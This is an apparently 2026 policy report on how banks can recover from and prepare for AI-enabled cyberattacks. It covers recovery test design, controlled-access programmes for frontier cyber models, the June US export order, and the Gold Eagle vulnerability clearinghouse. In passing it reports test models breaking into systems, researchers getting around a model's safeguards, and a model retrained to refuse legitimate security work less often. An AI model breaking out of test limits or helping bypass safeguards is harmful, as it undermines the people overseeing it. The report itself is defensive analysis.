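Market infrastructures have a stricter target. Under CPMI-IOSCO's 2016 guidance, they should design and test their systems to safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme but plausible cases. A later review covered 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions as of February 2021, and The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs* reports that a small number had no recovery plans designed to meet the target.

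Critics object that a fixed deadline pushes firms to restart before they have removed the intruder. *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario*, by the consulting firm Protiviti, argues for "safe but rapid" recovery over a mandated time. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a system could restart after two hours with a 30% chance that the intruder stops it again for 48 hours, or after nine hours with a 5% chance. The expected outage is 16.4 hours for the fast restart and 11.4 hours for the slow one. The fast restart would have the shorter expected outage only if its chance of a second stoppage were below about 20%.

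But some hours of downtime do more harm than others. If a system restarts at noon, the whole day's payments may still settle, even if it fails again overnight. A restart at 19:00 may be too late for any of them to settle.

The conflict is also narrower than the critics suggest, because the guidance asks operators to be able to restart within two hours but doesn't order them to do so. It tells them to use judgement so that resuming doesn't increase the danger, and to plan for missing the target. The 2026 toolkit adds that a two-hour restart probably depends on the data being intact. When the data are damaged, finishing settlement by the end of the day matters more than restarting quickly, and an operator may be able to do that by other means while the main system stays off.

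### A bank attacked at 10:00

The two-hour aim doesn't apply to the hypothetical bank, but the settlement system closes at 18:00. The bank's technicians need three hours to rebuild the payment servers, two to load the data, two to reconcile and one to test. If they start at 11:00, they finish at 19:00, an hour too late. The bank has to work backwards from the closing time to see what it can still do that day.

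| Latest time | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | Hold all outgoing payments | False orders may be among them, and settlement is final |
| 10:30 | Tell the central bank and the settlement operator | Other banks can hold back money that would get stuck |
| 11:00 | Repair the running system or rebuild it | Every hour of delay moves the restart back by an hour |
| 14:00 | Start the manual service | It needs an hour to prepare, two to send and one in reserve |
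| 14:00 | Choose which copy of the data to restore | The rebuilt servers are ready to load it |
| 16:00 | Ask the operator to close later, or accept that most payments will wait | Other banks need notice to keep staff at work |
| 19:00 | Ask partners to reconnect the bank | The tests are complete, and the partners can check the evidence overnight |

The hardest decision is whether to start the manual service at 14:00, because the technicians may believe they are close to a solution and the service takes 30 people away from other work. If the manager waits until 16:00, the first payment leaves at 17:00 and only 150 of the 300 payments go out before the close. The manager should start the manual service on time even if a repair looks likely, because leaving wages unpaid is worse than losing an afternoon's work to an unnecessary start.

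If all 300 urgent payments have gone out, the bank has little reason to ask for a later closing time, which would inconvenience every other bank. The remaining 23,700 payments wait until morning. If the restored software can send 6,000 an hour, clearing them will take about four hours, and new payments will arrive during that time. To finish by noon, the bank has to reconnect by 08:00 at the latest.

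### Testing one bank

Supervisors now put more weight on recovery because they expect more attacks to succeed, according to *When machines attack*. Banks can test themselves in two main ways. A threat-led penetration test shows whether skilled attackers can get in and whether anyone notices, while a recovery test assumes the attack has succeeded.

The best-known schemes for threat-led tests are CBEST, which the British authorities launched in 2014, and TIBER-EU, the European framework that followed in 2018. The bank first chooses the critical services to test. A specialist firm then studies which attackers might want to harm the bank and what they could learn about it from outside. Testers known as the red team use those attackers' methods against the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real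 attack.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the test also covers the later stages of an attack. Afterwards, both sides review what happened, and the bank plans its repairs.

These tests are realistic but slow. The attack phase lasts weeks or months, and CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit notes that the whole test can easily take more than a year. A test that ends in December 2026 may therefore imitate attackers as the specialists described them before Mythos Preview existed. Red teams can use AI agents to find attack routes faster, but the toolkit warns that agents without enough restrictions create new risks on live systems. The summer's break-ins by test models give banks good reason to insist on those restrictions.

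A red team can't destroy a bank's live ledger to test whether the bank can rebuild it. The European Central Bank (ECB) examined recovery separately in its 2024 cyber resilience stress test. It gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. All 109 answered a questionnaire and submitted documents on how they would respond. A sample of 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test, and supervisors visited them.

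The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told them to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, and better assess their likely losses and their dependence on outside technology suppliers. The ECB used the findings in its yearly assessment of each bank, but they did not directly change the bank's capital guidance. About three-quarters of the banks supplied only answers and documents, so the exercise is better evidence about the banks' plans than about their ability to carry them out.

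Hong Kong also has a gap between what banks have planned and what they have shown they can do. *Operational Resilience* (2026), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), reports that a survey of the city's banks found all of them had set tolerances for disruption, mapped their dependencies and tested scenarios by the end of May 2026. Days later, HKMA announced a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework, which will stress test how banks respond to and recover from an actual breach. An industry group is helping to develop the framework, and HKMA planned a first run with selected banks for late 2026. The decision to build it suggests that HKMA doesn't consider the completed steps enough.

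### Making a test resemble an AI-driven attack

Many recovery tests simulate one attack on one system while everything else works. An attacker who can start hundreds of AI agents has no reason to attack only one system at a time. CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit suggests harder scenarios in which several attacks happen at once, some meant to distract defenders, and more than one layer of protection fails.

Simulating several break-ins at once tests whether the bank has enough investigators. If it has 12 and each break-in needs four, it can handle three at once. A test with five would force managers to leave two uninvestigated or shut down more systems than they would like.

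The test should also include a flaw that has no patch. Halfway through the recovery, the organisers could announce that the intruder has used the same flaw to re-enter a rebuilt server. A bank whose plan relies on installing the latest software version would then have to find another defence during the test.

Finally, the same exercise should simulate the failure of a supplier. Hong Kong's authorities have begun mapping the technology that financial firms share (HKMA, 2026), and such a map could help organisers choose which supplier. The most revealing choice would be one that the recovery depends on, such as the cloud company that stores the backups. Organisers could also choose the outside investigators. If 20 banks have hired the same firm for emergencies and attackers hit ten of them in one week, most of those ten may wait days for help. In its June circular, HKMA tells banks to make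 sure that such firms have the resources to step in. A single bank can only partly test whether they do, so exercises across many firms have to cover the rest.

The timing of an outage also matters. In one of the toolkit's examples, a shared provider fails for four hours in the afternoon, just before the settlement system closes, and the five largest banks cannot send payments. If the provider failed at 08:00 instead, the banks would have most of the day to catch up.

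### Why recovery plans fail

A backup that nobody has restored in full may take far longer to restore than the plan assumes. Suppose a bank tests its backups each quarter by restoring one two-terabyte database over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second, which takes about 27 minutes. If an attack destroyed everything, restoring all 200 terabytes over the same connection would take almost two days, even if nothing went wrong.

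Partial tests also miss circular dependencies, because the systems outside the test are still working. In a real attack, the backup program may need the directory to check passwords, while the directory itself has to be restored from a backup. The recovery plan and the emergency phone numbers may be on a server that the intruder has locked.

Manual work fails for a different reason, which is that staff can keep a few important transactions moving by hand but cannot process the volume a digital service handles. When ransomware hit the currency dealer Travelex on New Year's Eve 2019, its branches continued with pen and paper, but British banks that relied on Travelex could not sell travel money online for weeks.

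Even a small manual service needs people who know how to run it. If only five of the 15 pairs in the example had practised on the spare terminals and the others needed 12 minutes per payment instead of six, the team would send 100 payments an hour. The 300 urgent payments would take three hours and use up the whole reserve before the 18:00 close.

A bank can find most of these faults by restoring all its critical systems onto spare machines, with the usual directory and password store switched off. This is expensive because it requires spare equipment and several days of skilled work. A smaller bank could instead restore one payment service each year, along with everything it depends on, and have staff send real payments by hand for an hour on a quiet day.

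## Deciding who may use the strongest models

A strong AI model speeds up almost every step of a bank's defence, from searching code to rebuilding servers, but it also speeds up attacks. The developers, not the banks, decide who gets such a model, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it can overrule them.

### Wide or narrow release

A developer whose new model is unusually good at finding security flaws can sell it to everyone with safeguards, or give it to a few chosen defenders first. Wide release helps more defenders but also helps any attacker who gets past the safeguards. Narrow release gives the chosen defenders a head start.

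Giving a new model to only a few organizations first works well for flaws in shared software but poorly for weaknesses that exist at only one bank. Suppose 1,000 banks use a ledger program from the same supplier. If the supplier alone gets the model, it can find and fix a flaw for all 1,000 banks before attackers have anything comparable. But each bank also has its own firewall rules and programs, which the supplier can't check. If 50 of the banks get the model too, the other 950 still have to wait to check their own.

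Restricting access to a model also depends on keeping outsiders from using stolen logins. If 200 organisations each let 50 employees use the model, and each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of having their login stolen, about ten logins will be stolen each year. Admitting ten times as many people would raise that to about 100, unless the developer also required safer ways to sign in.

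### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

A *controlled-access programme* gives vetted users a model or capability that the developer withholds from the public. The two largest programmes began with opposite approaches.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about fifty organisations, mostly makers of widely used software, and Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of their use of Mythos Preview. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

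OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. By April it was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It was focusing less on limiting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse legitimate security work less often, according to *When machines attack*. The model was not meant to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

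The two programmes have since become more alike. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | Defense Access, for monitoring, incident response and studying malware | Daybreak Blue, for defensive work inside an organisation |
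| Second tier | Red Team Access, for testing defences by attacking them | Daybreak Red, for advanced work that OpenAI approves separately |
| Third tier | Specialized Access, which includes the former Glasswing members | None |
| What users get | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models in every tier, with fewer blocks in higher tiers | General models with looser safeguards in Blue, models trained for security work in Red |

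Individual researchers can apply for Anthropic's first tier, but only organisations can apply for the second, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. It adds that first-tier users must switch to phishing-resistant sign-in by 15 December and stop using API keys. These keys are long passwords that let one program use another, and anyone who copies one can use it.

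OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended work and how much the applicant could improve security for others, and it does not approve applicants automatically (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). It advises most companies to start with Blue (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). Blue would suit a payments team that wants a model to search its own code, but a bank's red team would need the second tier at either company.

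By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to its Mythos models, and the answers, for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Banks may dislike this condition because the records could include a list of their own unfixed security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company is preparing an alternative in which the records stay on the customer's systems and automated monitoring runs there.

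Exclusive access can also lose its value quickly. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers on 5 November. Twelve days later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026) reports that the public model has the same cyber capabilities, and concludes that banks must assume attackers now have their defenders' tools. That is a sensible assumption about attackers who get around the public model's safeguards, but it is too broad for attackers in general as long as those safeguards mostly hold.

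### Which banks and payment firms got in

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. About two weeks later, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that Bank of America had also taken part from the start, according to a source. It also reported that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup had since gained access. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorganChase had received an unfair advantage. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution that had the model.

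Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, which did not have access, said that every bank was trying to get it but that he thought it right to limit access for now. British banks expected a shorter wait. On 16 April, an Anthropic executive said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

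The June expansion added shared financial systems, including SWIFT and the New York Stock Exchange. SWIFT's admission may help a small bank more than the bank's own admission would have, because a repair to SWIFT's software protects every member. OpenAI's programme also includes banks, among them US Bank (OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*). It is impossible to say how many banks have access in total, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June (The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners*, 2026).

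### The export controls of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Friday 12 June, a US Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). American banks lost access along with foreign ones, though Anthropic's older models kept working.

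The government issued the order after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic said that weaker public models could do the same work. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gives another reason: a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order at the time. Outsiders therefore could not check which reason the order gave.

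Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted about 100 "trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5. These were vetted US organisations, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure companies, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide on 1 July.

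| Period | Fable 5, for the public | Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | Mythos 5, for foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Available | Available | Available to those already admitted |
| 12–26 June | Off | Off | Off |
| 26–30 June | Off | Returning | Off |
| 1 July | Available | Available | Still waiting for approval |

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. Some of them may have waited a long time. According to the Korean forum summary, which is a second-hand account, the next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to certain US organisations until October. Anthropic says only that a small set of vetted organisations had access.

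### What the episode meant for banks outside the United States

In Frankfurt the order took effect shortly before midnight on a Friday. If the hypothetical bank whose AI model sorts 1,000 false alarms a day had relied on Fable 5, it would have needed about 20 extra analysts for almost three weeks, starting that Saturday morning. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few banks can have depended on it yet. A similar order today could do much more harm.

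*When machines attack* calls this a "sovereign access risk", meaning that one government's decision can cut off firms in other countries. The usual precautions against losing a supplier don't work well against it. Renting the model from a data centre in Europe wouldn't have helped, because the order applied to people based on their nationality, wherever the servers were.

A second American supplier only partly protects a bank from losing access to models. On the day of Lutnick's exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer limiting a release in this way at the government's request. Customers kept the OpenAI models they already had, so a bank with both suppliers could have carried on in June with an older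 OpenAI model. But if the government restricted both companies at once, the bank would lose access to both.

A bank outside the United States needs a fallback that no foreign government can switch off, such as an open-weight model on its own servers. This model will be weaker than the best closed models, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which some banks may not want near their payment systems. The bank can reduce that worry by running the model without an internet connection and using it only to read copies of logs and code.

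The same thing could happen again, because Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 do not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order cancelled. Even if such an order is unlawful, a bank can't rely on a court to restore access to a model within hours.

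The ban was also a risk for American banks. They settle euro payments through European systems and trade with European banks, so a flaw that a foreign partner couldn't look for in June could have hurt them too.

### What governments can do

Treasury Secretary Bessent sought a larger role in AI policy partly because financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems vulnerable, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026).

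The official American approach is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up cooperation between developers and the government over the release of frontier models. It also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), this reflects a preference for partnerships over new rules. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and safeguards, warn them quickly when someone finds a serious way around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

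Voluntary promises can be made and adapted quickly, but they give a bank little certainty. The Commerce Department issued its compulsory order to Anthropic ten days after the president signed the voluntary scheme. Foreign banks have no part in these arrangements and can't count on any warning when they change.

Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England urges governments to have models tested before release. If supervisors saw the results a few weeks early, they could tell banks which weaknesses to close first. But testing has limits. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private firms had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, and the government still intervened three days after launch. Someone also has to decide which results are bad enough to stop a release. Anthropic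 is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others a common scale for judging how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is, but the scale is voluntary.

Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three is law. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law, which it says the June order lacked.

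A licensing law would delay defenders as well as attackers. If open-weight models trail the strongest models by four to seven months, a 60-day review would use up about 30% to 50% of the time before attackers have a comparable model. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights. The law would harm banks less if vetted defenders could use the model during the review.

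The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the European Commission, from August 2026, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can use these powers to keep a dangerous model off the European market, but not to make an American company offer its best model to European banks or to make the US government allow it.

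If a country built its own model, no one abroad could block its access. But building one as capable as the strongest models takes enormous computing power and scarce specialists, and a country that starts late may stay behind. A less expensive option is for a government or a group of banks to train an open-weight model further for defence and run it on domestic servers. Small banks could share it instead of each buying the hardware. It would probably not match the best American models, but it could search code for flaws and sort security alerts the next time access to those models is interrupted.

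### The dispute over cryptography research

In December the debate over who may use a model widened to include who may know what it has found. Card payments, online banking and SWIFT messages all depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping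 to develop new attacks.

A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method would be harder for banks to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. Many banks use the same few methods, and replacing one can mean changing cards, payment terminals and connections to other banks over several years. Publishing the details early would help attackers while the old method is still in use, but keeping them secret for long would leave banks unaware that they should start replacing it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

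Even without the details of an attack, banks can prepare by listing where they use each method and which supplier would have to change it. The companies could then compromise on disclosure by telling standards bodies and payment equipment makers which method to replace, while withholding the working attack.

### What access costs and who can afford it

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, has compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that banks are increasingly frustrated by the cost.

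Dimon has a point, since the developers earn money from a danger that their own products increase. But they did not put the flaws into banks' software. Some flaws, like the one in OpenBSD, were decades old, and attackers could have found them first. A bank that refused to pay would still face attackers who use models from other companies. Dimon's own bank was also among the first to get Mythos Preview, when Anthropic was offering credits to cover much of the early use.

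The models' prices have fallen quickly. Mythos Preview cost $25 for every million tokens it read and $125 for every million it wrote, once the free credits ran out. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, according to SecurityWeek, and Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 and $40. Suppose a large bank has a model search all its code, reading 20 billion tokens and writing one billion. At list prices, the search would have cost $625,000 with Mythos Preview and would now cost $200,000 with Mythos 5.2.

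Paying staff to act on the results now costs at least as much as the search itself. If the search produces 1,000 reports and each takes two hours to check, at $100 an hour, checking them costs another $200,000, not including repairs.

A small bank with a twentieth of the code would pay only $10,000 for the same kind of search, but it may have nobody who can judge the reports. Most of its software also belongs to suppliers, whose licences may forbid the search. Such a bank gains most when its suppliers have access, and many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June were suppliers of this kind. Anthropic has also been building Mythos into security products that defenders already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A small bank may therefore benefit without applying for access.

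OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders without the resources of the largest companies (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Charities, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can apply for credits. Governments commonly count banking as critical infrastructure, so a small bank could reasonably apply. However, *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee money or access to a model.

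A bank that builds its alarm sorting around a model it runs on free credits may find it hard to stop using it when the credits run out. Before accepting the credits, the bank should work out what the service would cost at full price and whether another model could take over.

### Testing the head-start argument

Releasing a model only to chosen defenders is unfair to everyone else, and is justified only if those defenders fix enough flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, although OpenAI had needed only weeks. But OpenAI can monitor its customers and close their accounts, which a developer can't do once people run an open-weight model themselves, so the more important date is when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

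AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, which would put that date for Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws suggests the lag may have been longer.

Defenders did not get enough done in that time. Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched about three flaws a day from those Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if nobody reported another flaw, and no developer can hope for a lead that long. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

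The head start made everyone who uses Firefox, including bank employees, safer, because Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in April. With a few months of early access, organisations that control their own code and have enough people to repair it can fix a large share of the flaws a model can find. A volunteer project with two maintainers would benefit more from money for another maintainer than from more months of exclusive access, which would mostly add to its backlog of reports.

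Banks fall between the two. If the lag holds, a bank that joins either programme this month might have one to four months to use it before an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra. That is long enough to search the website where firms enter payments for flaws and repair the worst ones, but far too short to replace an old ledger.

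## Sharing vulnerabilities and coordinating the response to an attack

A bank that searches its software with a strong model will also find flaws in programs that other banks use. If it doesn't report them, those banks stay exposed, and a thief may be the next to find the same flaws. Once an attack on shared software has begun, the banks also have to act together, because each one's decision to cut a connection affects the others' payments.

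### Why firms share too little

Suppose a bank finds a flaw in a payment gateway that 200 other banks also use. It has already switched off the faulty feature on its own servers, so a proper repair is worth only another €10,000 to it. Writing a usable report and answering the supplier's questions would take €20,000 of staff time. The bank's lawyers put the expected cost of lawsuits and fines at €30,000, because the report would prove that the bank knew of the flaw. Reporting the flaw would therefore lose the bank €40,000, even if it saved the other banks €10,000 each, or €2 million in total.

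Legal protection would remove the €30,000 cost, but the bank would still lose €10,000 by sending the report. If someone else also did more than half of the work on the report, the bank would gain by sending it.

Banks share more than this calculation suggests because they expect warnings in return. Financial firms have exchanged warnings since 1999 through FS-ISAC, a membership organisation. But a member that only reads them gets nearly the same benefit as one that contributes.

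In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat, including vulnerabilities, with the government or each other. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a longer renewal. He wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension to 2035. The current extension ends on 11 December.

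The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not shared before, which would be a loss because they may hold information nobody else has.

### How a flaw passes through Gold Eagle

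The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to collect the flaws that AI models find, remove duplicates and get the most dangerous ones repaired first. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists six officials who formally make up the clearinghouse, including the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House's launch statement (2026) mentioned open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies but did not name any. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle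 initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

If an American bank reports the flaw in the payment gateway, Gold Eagle's software first screens the report and compares it with earlier ones. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, an older platform that CISA uses for this work (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). CERT/CC, a group of specialists at Carnegie Mellon University, runs VINCE. Under its ordinary procedure, described in CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the person who reports a flaw gets a tracking number, and the report stays "pending" while coordinators ask questions. Once they accept the case, they work with the gateway's maker on a repair and a date for making the flaw public.

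The government also wants to influence which flaws are fixed first. A White House official told The Record and other reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would rank the flaws and help fix them. The government can contribute knowledge that a software maker lacks, such as which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting. Gold Eagle then passes the fix, or advice on managing without one, to suppliers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

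Gold Eagle deals only with vulnerabilities. A bank that is already under attack has to report the incident through the normal channels, as Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) points out.

Gold Eagle can't order a company to write a patch or a bank to install one. CISA can set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws, but the deadlines don't guarantee that the flaws get fixed. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a security executive who says agencies are missing the deadlines in CISA's catalogue of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers have used.

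It is too early to say whether Gold Eagle works. The White House said at the launch that it had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still found it unclear how much value the programme would create. The government does not appear to have since published how many reports came in or how many flaws suppliers repaired. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the programme should record repair rates and times before and after its launch, because otherwise nobody will know if it helped.

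### The objections to Gold Eagle

Banks may hesitate to use the new bank cybersecurity hub for legal reasons. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). He thought companies would be most hesitant to report flaws that don't yet have a fix, which are the ones other firms most need to know about.

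The 2015 law addresses part of this, because its protections cover confidentiality and regulatory enforcement as well as lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still advises firms to check whether the law fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle, and suggests that contracts could fill any gaps. A bank can also report anonymously through VINCE, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. That works well for a flaw in a gateway that 201 banks use, but badly for a flaw in a program that only one bank runs, because the report itself identifies the bank. Neither protection helps if a supervisor finds the same flaw in an ordinary inspection and asks why the bank left it open.

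Critics also doubt that the right people are in charge. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would manage daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA settled part of this on 14 August, when it stated in a fact sheet that it helps run the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should instead restore CISA's lost staff and partnerships. Moussouris objected that the Treasury has no experience of coordinating repairs and no relationships with the researchers and software makers who have to trust the coordinator. In the Treasury's favour, it already works with the large banks that were among the first users of Mythos Preview.

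Staffing may be a bigger problem than leadership. Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts and fears that reports could wait weeks or months. If ten analysts could each review 20 reports a week, they would need more than 22 weeks to clear a backlog the size of Anthropic's in November, which held 4,458 open-source flaws, even if no new reports arrived. Removing duplicates automatically would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to deal with each genuine case.

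The clearinghouse also has private competitors. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell repairs through Lightwell. Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, hopes they can work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until one exists, a bank could report the same flaw in four places or assume someone else has reported it.

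A central store of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. Moussouris argues that an attacker has little reason to break into a thousand organisations when one break-in could yield the flaws of all of them. Government systems are vulnerable too. Arghire (2026) reports in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, disconnected some of its systems in November after a cyber incident. The report does not link the incident to Gold Eagle.

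Officials said in July that they were building a way to share information about flaws without leaks. Limiting which reports each coordinator can open could make a theft less damaging. If a database holds reports on 1,000 unrepaired flaws and each coordinator can open only the 20 assigned to them, one stolen login exposes 2% of the reports. However, the software that searches for duplicates needs wider access, so an attacker who controls it could still get everything.

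The doubts about repairs are harder to answer. Several practitioners Muncaster quotes say organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, and a clearinghouse doesn't supply more engineers or more time when a service can be taken offline. A central ranking can also be wrong for a particular user, since a hospital and a bank need different flaws fixed first. Gold Eagle is therefore likely to help most with the last step, telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. That would be especially useful to a small bank with no staff to work this out.

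A warning doesn't always protect the firms that receive it. New York State's financial regulator warned banks in the summer about a flaw in a supplier's software. By 17 August, it had acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the companies it oversees (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*).

### The first 48 hours of an attack on a shared supplier

Suppose 60 banks in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Singapore use the faulty gateway, and attackers find the flaw before the supplier repairs it. At 06:00 on a Thursday, a bank in Frankfurt notices false payment orders coming through the gateway.

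| Hour | Frankfurt time | Event | Who has to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 06:00 | The Frankfurt bank finds the false orders and cuts its connection | The supplier and the central bank, at once |
| 1 | Thursday 07:00 | Singapore's deadline passes, if the bank's branch there is seriously affected | The Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| 2 | Thursday 08:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major under DORA | Its supervisor, within four hours |
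| 3 | Thursday 09:00 | The supplier confirms that every copy of the gateway has the flaw | All 60 banks, at once |
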